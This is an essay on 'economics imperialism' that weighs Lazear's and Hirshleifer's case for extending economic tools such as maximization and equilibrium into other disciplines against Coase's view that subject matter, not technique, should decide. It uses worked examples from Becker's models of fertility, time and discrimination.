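# Whether Portable Formal Tools Justify One Discipline's Expansion into Others

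## What it means for one discipline to take over another's questions

In *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, the economist Gary Becker (1960) explained family size with the theory economists use for purchases of cars and houses. He argued that parents weigh the satisfaction children bring against what they cost. Demographers, sociologists and psychologists had already worked on the question, in his view without much success. In a later version of the theory, recounted in *Economic Imperialism* (Lazear, 1999), women with high wages are less likely to have children than women with low wages because they lose more pay for each hour they spend raising a child.

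Economists and their critics use the term "economics imperialism" for the persistent use of economic theory to explain what another discipline has treated as its own subject matter. Since the 1950s economists have applied their theory to voting, crime, racial discrimination, marriage, religion and suicide, among other topics. Many of them are proud of this (Lazear thinks the tools succeed because they are rigorous and general), while many scholars in the other disciplines resent it. The older phrase, "economic imperialism", also covers the empires that nations build for economic gain, so the philosopher of science Uskali Mäki (2008) proposed the extra "s" in *Economics Imperialism*.

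### From the business of life to choice under scarcity

Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist around 1900, defined economics as "a study of mankind in the ordinary business of life". He meant the part of life most closely connected with getting and using the material things that wellbeing requires. This definition sets the limits of economics by subject, so it includes wages and presumably excludes courtship and prayer.

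Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that definitions of economics based on material welfare did not describe what economists already did. A theory of wages covers the members of an orchestra as well as sewage collectors, though the orchestra's work has no bearing on material welfare. He also argued that choosing between material and immaterial things is itself an economic problem. A man alone on an island has to economize on his twenty-four hours a day, dividing them between producing goods and leisure.

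Robbins found three conditions that make this a problem. The man wants more than one thing, he cannot have as much of each as he would like, and he can put his time to more than one use. If any of these conditions is missing, he has nothing to decide. People who could neither trade manna from heaven nor save it for later, for example, had no way to economize on it, even if it was scarce. Robbins concluded that economics studies behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses".

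Lionel Robbins recognized how widely his definition of economics applied. He called the older definition classificatory because it covered only certain kinds of conduct. He called his own analytical because it picked out an aspect that any conduct may have, the way scarcity shapes it. Growing potatoes has that aspect, and so does writing philosophy if the philosopher gives up something else to do it.

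Robbins's definition permitted economics to expand, but it hardly explains the expansion. For a generation economists made little use of the freedom it gave them. *Defining economics* (Backhouse and Medema 2009) traces about three decades of argument before the profession accepted the definition. Robbins himself mostly kept to markets in his later chapters, as Becker remarked in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976). James Buchanan did as much as anyone to bring economics into the study of politics, yet he criticized the definition and preferred to define economics by exchange. Mäki also points out that the definition, strictly applied, excludes some plainly economic matters, such as innovation and entrepreneurship.

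George Stigler (1984), in *Economics*, thought that Robbins's definition makes economics the study of all purposive behaviour. He also saw the danger that one can make the definition fit anything by saying that whatever people do is what they wanted to do. A drunk driver's wrecked car then becomes an occasional by-product of efficiently combining a taste for speed with a taste for liquor. He answered that economists add a hypothesis that could turn out wrong, which is that people on average correctly anticipate the consequences of their actions.

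Stigler counted four fields where economists had built up a literature and a body of specialists: law, economic history, social behaviour (including crime, marriage and fertility) and politics. Earlier writers had also applied economics outside markets, but with less ambition. Philip Wicksteed had analysed how Julius Caesar, surprised by an enemy, divided his time between moving his troops and exhorting them. Stigler noted that nobody followed this up with a manual of efficient conduct for later commanders.

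In his 1976 book, Becker gave up on defining economics and looked to its approach for what set it apart. Mäki describes that approach, partly in Becker's words, as the "relentless and unflinching" application of a core set of principles. Jack Hirshleifer made the broadest claim, in a 1985 article that Mäki quotes. He wrote that scarcity, cost, preferences and opportunities are "truly universal in applicability", and that economists organize them into two linked processes: individuals choose the best option open to them, and their choices settle into an equilibrium, a state that no longer tends to change. He did not limit people's ends to material goods, and listed reputation, sex, eternal salvation and a good night's sleep as examples.

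### When expansion becomes imperialism

Mäki's account of imperialism starts with the scope of a theory, which is the set of kinds of facts that researchers take the theory to explain. Scope can grow or shrink as they try the theory on new material. Expansionism is the persistent attempt to make one theory explain more kinds of facts. It becomes imperialism when the new facts lie in another discipline's territory. A discipline's territory consists of the facts that its researchers have conventionally taken it as their job to explain, whether or not they have succeeded or even tried.

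A discipline can therefore expand without imperialism. When economists began to study charities and other non-profit bodies, Gordon Tullock held that they were founding a new field rather than invading someone else's. Mäki regards the difference between founding and invading as a historical accident, and the study of fertility supports his view well. Becker presented his theory of population as a generalization of the one proposed by Thomas Malthus, who was also an economist. But Stigler says that economists "pretty well abandoned" the subject between 1860 and 1960. Becker's move counts as imperialism because other disciplines were studying birth rates when he arrived, not because of anything in the subject itself.

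Lazear defines economic imperialism as any extension of economics beyond its classical topics (consumers, firms, explicit markets, and the economy as a whole), and he includes the study of how firms manage their staff. On Mäki's definitions, however, studying staff management is imperialism only if another discipline had already taken on the task.

Other philosophers include disapproval in their definitions of imperialism. Steve Clarke and Adrian Walsh define it as "the illegitimate occupation of another's territory", and John Dupré describes it partly as pushing an idea into areas where it often provides little illumination. Mäki, in *Scientific Imperialism*, objects that this settles by definition whether an expansion is bad, which we ought to find out case by case. The neutral definition seems better here, since the parties disagree about whether the expansion is any good.

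Mäki distinguishes three kinds of disciplinary imperialism. Imperialism of *scope* is the kind discussed so far, in which economists set out to explain what sociologists regard as theirs to explain. Imperialism of *style* concerns techniques and standards of inquiry. When Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman published *Time on the Cross*, their 1974 study of American slavery, they implicitly demanded that historians of slavery master economic theory and statistics, and Stigler thought this demand frightened traditional historians. In imperialism of *standing*, one discipline gains prestige, power and resources while another loses them.

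A discipline can gain scope, style or standing in another field without gaining the others. Economists may publish on marriage for years without changing how sociologists work, so economics widens its scope but does not spread its style. Stigler reported that every respectable law school had to have its own economist, although few lawyers had come to like economics and even fewer had learned any. Economics had gained standing in law, or at least posts, with little change in the style of legal work.

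### Formal tools, and why rigor is not truth

A *formal tool* is a mathematical model, theorem or method of derivation that one can state without reference to any one subject matter. Becker used constrained maximization. In a slightly simplified notation, let n be the number of children, q the amount that parents spend on each, y the quantity of other goods they buy, p the price of those goods and I their income. Parents choose n, q and y so as to make their satisfaction U(n, q, y) as large as possible, subject to the budget

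nq + py = I.

At the best choice, the last dollar must bring the same extra satisfaction wherever they spend it (otherwise they could do better by moving it). One more child costs q dollars. One more dollar spent on every child costs n dollars. So

Uₙ / q = U_q / n = U_y / p,

where Uₙ is the extra satisfaction per additional child, and likewise for the other two.

Every step above still holds if n is the number of cars rather than children and q is the amount spent on each. This is an example of *portability*, which means that a formal tool can be applied to a new subject with little change to its mathematics. After drafting his paper, Becker discovered that Henri Theil had already analyzed the interaction of quality and quantity in an article on household budgets.

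Becker's prediction, however, depended on more than the mathematics. In the estimates he cited for cars, a one percent rise in income raised total spending by about two percent but the number of cars by only about 0.3 percent, because richer households mostly bought better cars. He expected children to follow the same pattern, with a small rise in their number and a large rise in spending on each. Yet he conceded that economic theory does not guarantee any rise in the number. He based the expectation on the resemblance between children and other durable goods, so someone who doubts the resemblance can accept his equations and still reject his prediction.

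The same goes for what counts as the price of a child. In 1960 Becker held that children cost rich parents no more than poor ones, since the rich merely choose to spend more, but he added in a footnote that the rich may put a higher value on the time children take. The later wage-based explanation that Lazear recounts depends on that qualification. More income by itself should lead parents to have slightly more children, but a higher wage also raises the cost of each child, which should lead them to have fewer. The formal tool allows for both effects, and only evidence about families can show which is larger.

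*Rigor* means that conclusions follow from stated assumptions by checkable steps. A rigorous argument can easily have a false conclusion, because its assumptions may be false. Suppose that every couple has complete control over how many children it has, and that a couple with complete control never has more children than it wants. It follows that no couple has more children than it wants. But Becker cites nineteenth-century Ireland, where women who married between the ages of 20 and 24 averaged more than eight live births. He infers from figures like these that families with little knowledge of contraception more often had too many children than too few.

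The false premise is Becker's own. He first assumed that each family perfectly controls the number and spacing of its births, said that he did so to simplify the analysis, and later considered what happens without that assumption. His assumption is an *idealization*, a deliberately false or simplified premise that lets people solve or understand a model. Every science uses idealizations. But you can't find out whether the conclusion would still hold under a true assumption just by checking the derivation.

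That requires *domain knowledge*, what specialists know about a subject's facts, institutions, data and exceptions, much of which is not in any model. For birth rates, it includes which social groups learned about contraception first, what their churches forbade and which customs set the age of marriage. Becker knew and used a fair amount of this. But a portable tool does not include such knowledge, so a newcomer can apply the tool without having it.

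Stigler, who supported the expansion, observed that economic historians who rely on standard economic theory tend to study how an institution worked at one moment and neglect how it changed, because the theory takes the institutions of a period as given. He thought that questions outside the theory had already lost attention.

### Three questions inside "justify"

People who ask whether generality and rigor justify the expansion may be asking any of three questions, which need separate answers: why the tools spread, whether the explanations are any good, and whether the newcomers are entitled to displace the specialists.

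Stigler suggested, "with limited confidence", that economics spread into other fields because its theory had become abstract. By 1907 Vilfredo Pareto was saying that an economic problem contains only goals and obstacles to reaching them, which are found everywhere. By 1940 good universities were teaching new economists to use the theory as a general tool for analysing maximizing behaviour, and after that it was easy to extend. This account may well be right, but it would explain the spread of the tools equally well if most of the resulting explanations were poor. Mäki lists intellectual fashion, disciplinary status and competition for resources among the reasons why scholars might adopt inferior explanations.

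Judging the explanations themselves requires another standard. Stigler asked whether people can explain and predict more with economic analysis than without it. He believed that economists were meeting this standard, though his examples are uneven. Economists could show that the main beneficiaries of American farm support were usually landowners, and they could measure the effects on sugar, dairy products and tobacco, but they could say little about why the programs multiplied in the 1930s rather than earlier or later. In law, Richard Posner had proposed that legal rules evolve to minimize the sum of the damage from an activity and the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements. Stigler admitted that nobody had found a persuasive way to test this, although law schools already had economists by then. Lazear's preferred "market test" measures adoption, since it counts imperialism as successful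 only if it influences how others work.

Displacement is a further step, which Stigler did not take. He expected training in economics to become essential in some branches of the neighbouring disciplines, but said this did not mean economists would take them over. He also doubted that economists could yet shed light on nationalism or religious piety. Lazear, by contrast, says economics can succeed in other fields either when economists replace the scholars outside economics or when those scholars adopt economists' methods.

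A discipline with a good explanation has a claim to displace another only if their explanations compete, and often they don't. In Becker's model, tastes for children may depend on a family's religion, race or age, and the model allows for fertility differences that come from tastes but doesn't predict them. A sociologist who explains why two religious groups want families of different sizes may be supplying what the economist's model leaves unexplained.

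Scholars disagree over these questions. Lazear holds that economists' rigor and generality justify their reach, and he takes their influence on other disciplines as evidence. Ronald Coase, whose work helped to found the economics of law, argued that a common subject matter is what holds a discipline together in the long run, so gains made in other fields by technique alone will not last. Dupré expects a successful idea to do worse the further scholars take it from the field where it began. Mäki accepts expansion in principle, but with constraints on what it unifies, how much the newly explained facts matter and how confidently economists press their claims. Others judge each model separately, whatever discipline it comes from, and ask its users to give new reasons in the new field for each idealization it relies on.

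## The case that rigorous, general tools earn their reach

In Lazear's view economics spread because of how economists work, and he rules out both luck and "the inherent charm of economists". The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version of his *Economic Imperialism* in 2000. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economists have a rigorous language that strips away complexity. Detail makes a description richer, but it also keeps the analyst from seeing what is essential.
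2. Economists assume that people maximize something, which lets them predict behaviour in new situations.
3. Economists want every model to end in an equilibrium, so they have to follow a change through everyone's reactions to it.
4. Economists expect people to take up any gain open to them, so a gain that nobody takes is a puzzle to explain.
5. None of this depends on markets or money, so the same tools answer questions in many fields.

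### What abstraction and maximization provide

In an old joke, a starving economist stranded with a can of food solves the problem by assuming a can opener. Lazear accepts this as a fair criticism of economists' readiness to "assume away what we believe to be unimportant or difficult details". He thinks the same readiness explains why economics succeeds where other social sciences fail. But a difficult detail can also be important, as the can opener is in the joke, because the economist can't eat without it.

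Lazear's clearest example of useful abstraction comes from the study of how firms manage staff. He quotes a textbook by George Milkovich and John Boudreau on whether a firm should want more staff turnover or less. They answer that it depends on the organization's circumstances. Lazear finds little to dispute in this answer, but he also finds no guidance in it. He replaces "circumstances" with three quantities: the worker's wage W, the value Q of what the worker produces at the firm, and the value A of the worker's best alternative.

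Suppose a worker's wage, W, is $50,000 a year, the worker's value to the firm, Q, is $30,000, and the value of the worker's best alternative, A, is $40,000. The firm loses $20,000 a year by keeping the worker, so it would pay up to that much for a resignation. The worker loses $10,000 a year by leaving, so any payment between $10,000 and $20,000 makes both better off. In general, the firm will offer up to W − Q and the worker will accept anything above W − A, so a deal is possible whenever A is greater than Q, regardless of the wage.

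It follows that a firm should lay people off when conditions there are worse than elsewhere, rather than whenever business is bad. Nobody could derive this from the textbook's answer. The rule leaves out how remaining colleagues will react, and A and Q are hard to estimate. Lazear replies that managers who lay someone off are already judging that person's worth to the firm, whether or not they write it down.

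Maximization matters to Lazear because the maximum of a function is a well-understood idea. If economists know what people are trying to maximize and what limits them, they can derive the response to any change, including one that nobody has seen before. Lazear concludes that social scientists who won't assume maximization can't predict behaviour in new situations. This is too strong, because a psychologist who knows that most people stay with whatever option is already ticked on a form can predict what they will do with a new form.

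### Becker's allocation of time

In "A Theory of the Allocation of Time" (1965), Becker treated households as small producers. People don't enjoy goods directly. They combine goods x with time t to produce the thing they want, z = f(x, t), so an evening at the opera takes a ticket and an evening. The full price of an activity is therefore the money it costs plus the pay a person could have earned in the same hours:

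full price = money + wage × hours.

Suppose there are two leisure activities. Activity G is heavy on goods, so it costs $90 and takes one hour. Activity T is heavy on time, so it costs $10 and takes three hours.

| | Full price at a wage of $10 | Full price at a wage of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| G ($90, 1 hour) | $100 | $140 |
| T ($10, 3 hours) | $40 | $160 |

G costs the low-wage person two and a half times as much as T, but it costs the high-wage person less than T. At a wage of $40, both activities cost $130.

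Suppose both people have the same tastes, and each splits their leisure budget, counting time as well as money, equally between G and T. The low-wage person then chooses two units of G for every five of T, and the high-wage person chooses eight of G for every seven of T. Their leisure looks very different even though their tastes are the same.

Economists value this result because differences in taste are easy to invent and hard to check. Anyone can claim that rich people go to the opera more because they like it more, but researchers can look up wages. Lazear admits that economists "are not particularly good at modeling taste differences", so the model appeals to them partly because it turns the question into one they have the tools to study. The time price also helps explain why people go to school when they are young. For a worker in mid-career, most of the cost of schooling is lost pay,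 while a child gives up very little pay.

The model can be tested, but Lazear's examples of expensive leisure don't test it. Opera tickets, restaurant meals and yachting fit a simpler explanation equally well: people with more money buy more expensive things. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare people who have the same total income from different sources. Someone who lives on an inheritance and could earn only $10 an hour gives up little income by taking time off, so this person should lean towards slow pastimes (T), while someone who earns the same total income at $50 an hour should lean towards expensive ones (G). If the two groups spent their leisure alike, or if the heirs avoided slow pastimes more, the model with equal tastes would have failed.

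Another way to test the model is to change the hours T takes. If T took two hours instead of three, its full price would fall from $40 to $30 for the low-wage person and from $160 to $110 for the high-wage person. The high-wage person's price falls more in both dollars and proportion, so high-wage people should be more inclined to take up T. Lazear reports that market data match the model's predictions, but he names no study at that point.

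After a bad result in either test, a defender could still argue that people maximize. The defender could say that salaried workers can't sell an extra hour, so the wage is the wrong price for their time, or that heirs have unusual tastes. Each explanation might be true but would need its own evidence. Lazear acknowledges that when results look irrational, economists re-examine the evidence or revise the theory, but almost never drop the assumption that people maximize something, "even if the something is unorthodox". His claim that economics is refutable therefore applies to particular models, while maximization itself is closer to a rule for building them.

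### Following effects through

Becker's study of racial discrimination (1957) shows what equilibrium analysis adds. He supposed that some employers dislike hiring Black workers and will pay to avoid it. An employer whose dislike is worth $2 an hour, facing a white wage of $20, hires an equally able Black worker only at $18 or less. Because employers differ in how strong this dislike is, a small number of Black workers can all find jobs with the least prejudiced employers, and the wage gap will be small even if most employers are badly prejudiced. The gap depends on the marginal employer, the most prejudiced one who still has to hire Black workers for all of them to find jobs, whose prejudice a survey of average attitudes would not measure.

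The model also implies that competitors without prejudice should eventually replace prejudiced employers, who pay more for the same work and so earn less on their capital. Wage gaps have nonetheless lasted a long time, so Lazear infers that the cause may lie elsewhere, perhaps in discrimination by customers or discrimination that people face before they look for a job.

This is a good but mixed case for the expansionists. Without the model, nobody would have had this particular reason to find a lasting gap surprising. But Gunnar Myrdal, himself an economist, had already argued in *An American Dilemma* (1944) that poverty, poor schooling and discrimination by whites reinforced one another. His readers already had an explanation that started before the labour market, though in Lazear's view a less rigorous one.

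Lazear's other main example is a reply to psychologists. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman (1998) surveyed people about their happiness and found Californians no happier than others, though most people think California is a pleasant place to live. Lazear thinks an economist should have expected this. Suppose everyone would pay $5,000 a year for the climate, and rents start out equal in California and Chicago. People move to California and bid up rents until living there costs $5,000 a year more. Californians still enjoy the climate, but the higher rent offsets that benefit, so they are no happier than anyone else.

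That version assumes everyone has the same tastes. Suppose instead that the amounts people would pay to live in California rather than Chicago are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000 a year, and that California has room for half of them. The rent gap again settles at $5,000. The marginal resident would pay exactly that much, so they don't mind which place they live in. The other Californians would have paid more than they do, so on average they are $2,500 a year better off than in Chicago.

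Whether this makes Californians happier than Chicagoans depends on which place people disagree about. If everyone finds Chicago equally agreeable and they disagree only about California, the average Californian is ahead of the average Chicagoan by $2,500. If they disagree only about Chicago, the average Chicagoan is ahead by the same amount.

Schkade and Kahneman compared Californians in general with other people, while equilibrium determines only how the marginal residents compare. Lazear's reply therefore shows that equal happiness is no evidence against the value of sunshine. But it predicts equal happiness only if tastes are alike or their differences happen to balance, and it assumes people can move freely, which jobs and relatives often prevent. If tastes differ, his argument is consistent with the survey finding either equal or unequal happiness.

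Some models have more than one equilibrium, so equilibrium alone doesn't settle even the main question. Lazear describes work by Denise DiPasquale and Edward Glaeser (1998) on riots. A person who expects to riot alone stays home for fear of arrest, but if thousands riot, the police can't catch many of them and rioting becomes fairly safe. Calm and riot are therefore both equilibria. Lazear acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis lacks a model of beliefs, which would determine which of the two occurs.

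### Why an untaken gain is a puzzle

For Lazear's argument, efficiency means that no remaining trade would leave everyone involved better off. When a model ends with some gain left over, economists ask what stopped people from taking it. Lazear says that efficiency's importance does not lie in defending the status quo.

His example is a supplier who deals with the same buyer for years. The supplier names a price and the buyer takes it or leaves it. Suppose the input costs the supplier $20, which both sides know, and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The supplier doesn't know that value, so it chooses the price P that maximizes its expected profit, (1 − P/100)(P − 20). That price is $60. But 40 percent of the time, the input is worth between $20 and $60 to the buyer, and no sale takes place even though both could have gained from one at a lower price.

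Many analysts would stop there because the story sounds like real bargaining, and Lazear complains that business strategy scholars who use game theory often do. He asks why two firms would put up with this year after year when the buyer could pay a fixed retainer for the right to set the price. The buyer would then offer $20 whenever the input was worth more than that, and every worthwhile sale would take place. In this example, the average gain per dealing rises from $24 to $32, and any retainer between $16 and $24 leaves both firms better off.

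The puzzle is useful because it suggests looking for retainers in real contracts. It also depends on the supplier's cost being common knowledge. If only the supplier knew the cost, the buyer would face the same problem in reverse and might offer too little. More generally, an economist who is sure that people don't leave gains unclaimed will be tempted to explain every apparent waste by some hidden cost. Whether people do find such gains is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by field.

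### Universal categories and theories that tie things together

Jack Hirshleifer's claim that the categories of economics are universal supports applying these tools to many fields. Mäki quotes him as saying that rational self-interested choice has a role in politics, warfare, mate selection, engineering design and statistical decisions. The categories do seem to apply that widely, since generals and suitors both have to give up one thing to get another. But if every choice involves a trade-off, finding one in a new kind of choice isn't a discovery, and economists still have to show that the trade-off explains what people do.

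Mäki gives a better reason to be impressed by wide scope. Most scientists and philosophers of science consider it an achievement for a theory to explain more kinds of facts. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell especially valued a form of this he called consilience, in which a theory built for one class of facts turns out to explain another that its builders did not have in mind. Economists developed the core of their theory for markets and only later applied it to voting and marriage, so Mäki thinks the conditions for consilience seem to be met. He adds that philosophers dispute whether the surprise makes a theory more credible.

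Becker's theory of divorce seems to be a good example of an economic model that works outside economics. As workers acquire skills that are useful only at their own firm, they become worth more there than elsewhere and less likely to leave. Becker argued that couples likewise build up things that are worth more inside the marriage than outside it, children above all. Lazear reports that the chance of separation falls over time in both cases, and that the data fit the same curve.

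A curve can fall simply because the most fragile cases end first. Suppose that half of a hundred couples have a 20 percent chance of separating each year, the other half have a 2 percent chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, 11 percent of the couples separate. By the tenth year, most of the fragile couples have gone and the rate is about 4.5 percent, even though no couple has built up anything that makes it more likely to last. The shared curve is therefore weak evidence that jobs and marriages last for the same reason.

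Robert Aumann, a mathematician who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work in game theory, went further than Lazear or Hirshleifer in making breadth a standard of success. Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A solution concept is a rule that picks which outcomes of a game count as the model's prediction. In a 1985 essay, which *Aumann's survey* (2005) quotes, he wrote that people should judge a solution concept "more by what it does than by what it is". By this standard, we should judge the assumption that people maximize utility mainly by how many things it helps us relate to one another, and much less by whether it looks plausible on its own.

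The essay bases this on a view of science as a whole. According to passages reproduced in *Game and Economic Theory* (Hart and Neyman, 1995), science aims at comprehension, which means fitting things together, covering a broad area and keeping the theory simple. Aumann saw game theory as a kind of "unified field" theory for the rational side of social science. It applies one set of methods to monopoly, taxation, voting and deterrence instead of using a separate construction for each.

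His own best result shows what he meant by fitting things together. Economists usually describe a competitive market by prices. Traders take the prices as given, and the prices settle where demand equals supply. Economists can also leave prices out and let groups of traders make any deal they like among themselves. The *core* is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by making such a deal. In 1964 Aumann proved that in a market with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect the whole, the two descriptions give exactly the same outcomes. Most of the other major solution concepts give those outcomes too. He concluded that market prices arise from the basic forces of a perfectly competitive market almost regardless of how one models those forces.

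This theorem is beautiful, and it helps people understand why prices exist. But it connects several models to one another and does not establish whether any actual market is close enough to a continuum of tiny traders. Oskar Morgenstern, who co-founded game theory, thought perfect competition was a mirage.

Aumann also held that scientific theories are not true or false, and that scientists are trying to organize their observations in a useful way. The economist Lars Syll objects in *Science and the quest for truth* that, on this view, it would hardly matter whether tooth fairies exist, so long as they help us understand what happens to children's teeth. Aumann has a partial answer, because his 1985 essay calls predictions "an excellent means of testing our comprehension", and belief in tooth fairies leads to poor predictions. But that answer means utility maximization must be judged on its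 predictions as well as its breadth. Albers, Güth and colleagues (1997) recall in *On the State of the Art in Game Theory* that Reinhard Selten, a game theorist who later shared a Nobel prize, agreed with some of the essay's points and disagreed with others.

The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) quotes Aumann as calling his subject "*Homo rationalis*", or rational man. Psychologists have found many experiments in which ordinary people don't maximize as rational man would. In one, a light flashes green three-quarters of the time and red one-quarter, at random, and people earn a dollar for each correct guess. Most guess green three-quarters of the time, which earns 62.5 cents a round on average, while always guessing green would earn 75 cents.

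Aumann told Hart (2005), in *An Interview with Robert Aumann*, that such results count only against a straw man. The claim is that people act in ways one could derive from rationality, and nobody says they consciously calculate the best choice. Milton Friedman had held much the same view. People learn by trial and error rules that serve them well in familiar situations, and the flashing lights used in experiments are usually unfamiliar. A commuter with two routes, one of which is faster on three days in four, soon takes that route every day.

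Aumann explains the ultimatum game in the same way. One player proposes how to divide 100 Deutsche Marks, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players often refused 20 marks, although they would never meet the other player and had nothing to gain by refusing. Aumann thinks they were following a rule against letting others push them around, which is useful in ordinary life, where people have reputations.

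This is a reasonable defence, and it can be tested. It would look weak if people still refused 20 marks after hundreds of anonymous games, when the setting had become familiar. Without such a test, a defender could describe almost any behaviour as a good rule applied in the wrong setting. Aumann's evidence from ordinary life is weaker than he suggests. He recalls research in which a small rise in the tax on alcohol, adding perhaps two percent to the price of a beer, had a marked effect on car accidents. This shows that drinkers respond to prices, but not that they weigh up their choices, because a drinker who sets aside the same sum for beer every week out of habit would also buy less when the price rises.

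### What Lazear leaves to other disciplines

Lazear concedes that economists have to simplify to be rigorous, and that simplifying narrows what they look at. He allows that scholars in sociology, anthropology and possibly psychology, who think more broadly, may therefore be "better at identifying issues", though he expects economists to give the better answers. He treats this as specialization rather than a flaw in economics, and appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least.

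Under this principle, other disciplines have a useful role even if economists are better at every task. Suppose that in a year an economist can either identify three new issues or answer six questions, and a sociologist can either identify two issues or answer one question. The economist gives up two answers for each issue identified, while the sociologist gives up only half an answer. The two will therefore get more done if the sociologist identifies issues and the economist answers questions. Lazear also grants that sociologists may be better at identifying issues.

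His argument from comparative advantage is therefore in tension with his other picture of success, in which economists force the outsiders out of business. He reports with satisfaction that financial economists replaced the management professors who had taught finance "almost to the person". Those professors had spent much of their time describing banks and other institutions, and he says elsewhere that describers notice things that theorists overlook. If he is right, a field that has got rid of its describers has lost its source of issues to study, unless the theorists have learned to notice those things themselves.

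### Which premises are about tools

Each of Lazear's premises combines a claim about the tools with a claim about results. The claims about the tools are largely correct, and anyone can check them by working through the models, but the claims about results need evidence from the field in question.

| Premise | Claim about the tool | Claim about results |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The language is precise and leaves out detail | The missing detail doesn't matter here |
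| Maximization | A stated goal and stated limits imply a response to any change | People respond in that way |
| Equilibrium | The analyst has to trace reactions until nothing tends to change | People here adjust fast and freely enough to get there |
| Efficiency | A leftover gain prompts a search for its cause | People here usually find and take such gains |
| Generality | The same mathematics applies to many subjects | It gives good answers in them |

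Lazear supports the argument from results with many separate cases and with his market test of adoption by other scholars. The cases deserve more weight than the market test, but they vary a good deal. His layoff rule gives managers a definite condition to look for. Becker's model of discrimination is just as rigorous, but on its own it would have led people to expect the wage gap to close.

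## The case that the subject matter should decide, not the tool

Ronald Coase expected economists to lose much of the ground they had gained in other disciplines, although he edited the *Journal of Law and Economics* for many years and a well-known theorem in the economics of law bears his name. He gave his reasons in *Economics and Contiguous Disciplines* (1978), first presented at a conference in Kiel in 1975. He warned his audience that he knew several of these disciplines only vaguely and would often assert things he had not carefully checked.

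### What holds a profession together

Coase suggests that a group of scholars may form a separate profession because they share techniques, a theory or a subject. He expects the subject to matter most in the long run, because scholars mostly choose techniques and theories to suit what they study. In the short run, a group that is good at some technique can enter a neighbouring field and even dominate it.

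Coase's simplest example is linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest mix of inputs that gives a required result, such as the cheapest diet with enough protein and vitamins. Economists who know the method can do useful work on diets or oil refining. But Coase didn't expect them to take over nutrition, since other scholars can learn the method too, and some will find it easier than most economists do. Cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on the gains and losses from a decision, is closer to economists' own work. Even there, he expected economists to play a useful but subordinate part, because public agencies choose the problems and economists in unfamiliar fields rely on other people's data.

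Becker's program is a harder case, because Becker offered a whole theory of behaviour. Coase grants that the people who vote and go to court are the same people who shop, so they should behave in broadly similar ways. But outside markets they have other purposes, may be less consistent, and act within different institutions. Understanding those purposes and institutions takes specialized knowledge that people in other disciplines are unlikely to acquire. The assumption that people maximize utility doesn't supply this knowledge, because it leaves open what they want. Coase thought the assumption had been "largely sterile" even within economics.

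Coase argued that economics had advanced further than neighbouring disciplines because economists could use what he called "the measuring rod of money". Money measures many of the things that matter to people in business, and figures on prices and incomes are usually available, so economists could state their hypotheses precisely and test them. Economists who move to politics or marriage lose most of these advantages. Coase therefore doubted that their analysis would work there without major modifications.

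This premise is sound, but it applies more to some topics than to others. Becker's full price of an activity includes the pay a person gives up to do it, which lets economists measure an evening at the opera or a year at school in money. But a wage doesn't measure how much a couple wants a third child or what a believer would give up for salvation, so economists keep more of their old strength when they study schooling than when they study religion.

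Coase also thought economists would bring some good habits to other fields. They are used to treating the economy as one connected system, so they look for connections that others miss. They also expect people to do less of anything that becomes more expensive. An economist who thinks of punishment as the price of crime will assume that heavier punishment reduces crime and ask only by how much. A criminologist might first ask whether burglars know what the sentence is. But the economists' ideas are simple, so lawyers and political scientists can learn them. Once they do, economists lose their main advantage over competitors who know more about the subject.

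Coase wrote that "we can expect a gradual displacement of economists from their newly won ground" where they had moved into a field by relying on a technique or an approach. In *Coase on Law and Economics*, Alan Cameron quotes this passage along with Coase's exception, which was that economists would stay where they needed to study another social system to understand the economic one. For example, they can't explain a market without knowing what property law allows people to sell, and families and schools affect who is available for which jobs.

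Economists still had plenty of unsolved problems in their own field, so Coase suspected that they had moved into others because they were "looking for fields in which they can have some success". Their work had also become more formal and mathematical. Formal analysis may leave out much of what matters about the economic system, and this makes it general enough to apply to any social system. If Coase is right, the tools are portable partly because they leave things out, so their portability isn't evidence that economists understand the new field.

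### How the forecast has fared

Economists had not retreated by 2010, when Davis (2010), in *Mäki on Economics Imperialism*, described the programs of Becker and Buchanan as still active. But Coase gave no date for his forecast and made it depend on resistance from other disciplines, so it would be hard to refute.

Coase's prediction that specialists in other fields would learn economics has held up better than his conclusion that economists would then be at a disadvantage and leave. Richard Posner, probably the best-known advocate of the economic analysis of law, is a judge who took up economics. But economists may stay and work alongside the lawyers who have learned from them, especially if economists keep producing new tools.

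Tools have also moved into economics. Davis calls this "reverse imperialism" and dates it mainly from the 1980s. Economists took game theory from mathematics, experiments from the wider sciences and much of behavioural economics from psychology. The new work became part of economics, although it departed from the older theory. This fits Coase's view quite well, since economists learned tools from other fields and kept their own subject.

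### Posner's reply, and Coase's own use of economics

Posner answered Coase in 1993, in an article that Cameron summarizes at length. He complained that Coase had too narrow a conception of economics and distrusted abstraction. He also pointed out that people who are not economists study the economic system too, so the subject can't be what sets economists apart. This is a good objection to Coase's definition of the profession but a weaker one to his forecast, which requires only that lawyers can learn basic economics more easily than economists can learn law.

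Coase disliked being called an enemy of theory. He said he had no objection to basic economic theory, but thought that economists used it in a way that "floats in the air", as if they were studying the circulation of the blood without a body. Posner and other Chicago economists held that formal models are useful as approximations and can reveal complications that simple theory misses. Both positions allow the use of models, but they differ over how much a modeller has to find out about the institutions first.

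After the financial crash of 2008, Posner (2009) modified his criticism in *Keynes and Coase*. He had come to think that John Maynard Keynes's informal analysis from 1936 explained the crisis better than the 75 years of increasingly mathematical work that followed. This is a large concession, but it concerns booms and slumps, which have always been part of economics. It gives lawyers little reason to stop using rational choice, though it should make people less confident that formal methods have worked well even within economics.

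In the same paper, Posner makes a sharper objection to Coase, who preferred case studies to statistics. Coase studied the British Post Office, American broadcasting regulation and privately owned lighthouses, and each time found that regulation did badly or that private business did well. Posner presumes that Coase picked his cases with government failure in mind. Someone can know an institution thoroughly and still have chosen it because it suited the argument. In *Ronald Coase and the Methodology of Economics*, Sam Peltzman accepts much of what Coase said about how seldom economists test their theories, but thinks that even pretending to be a science of testable predictions gives economics a useful rigor.

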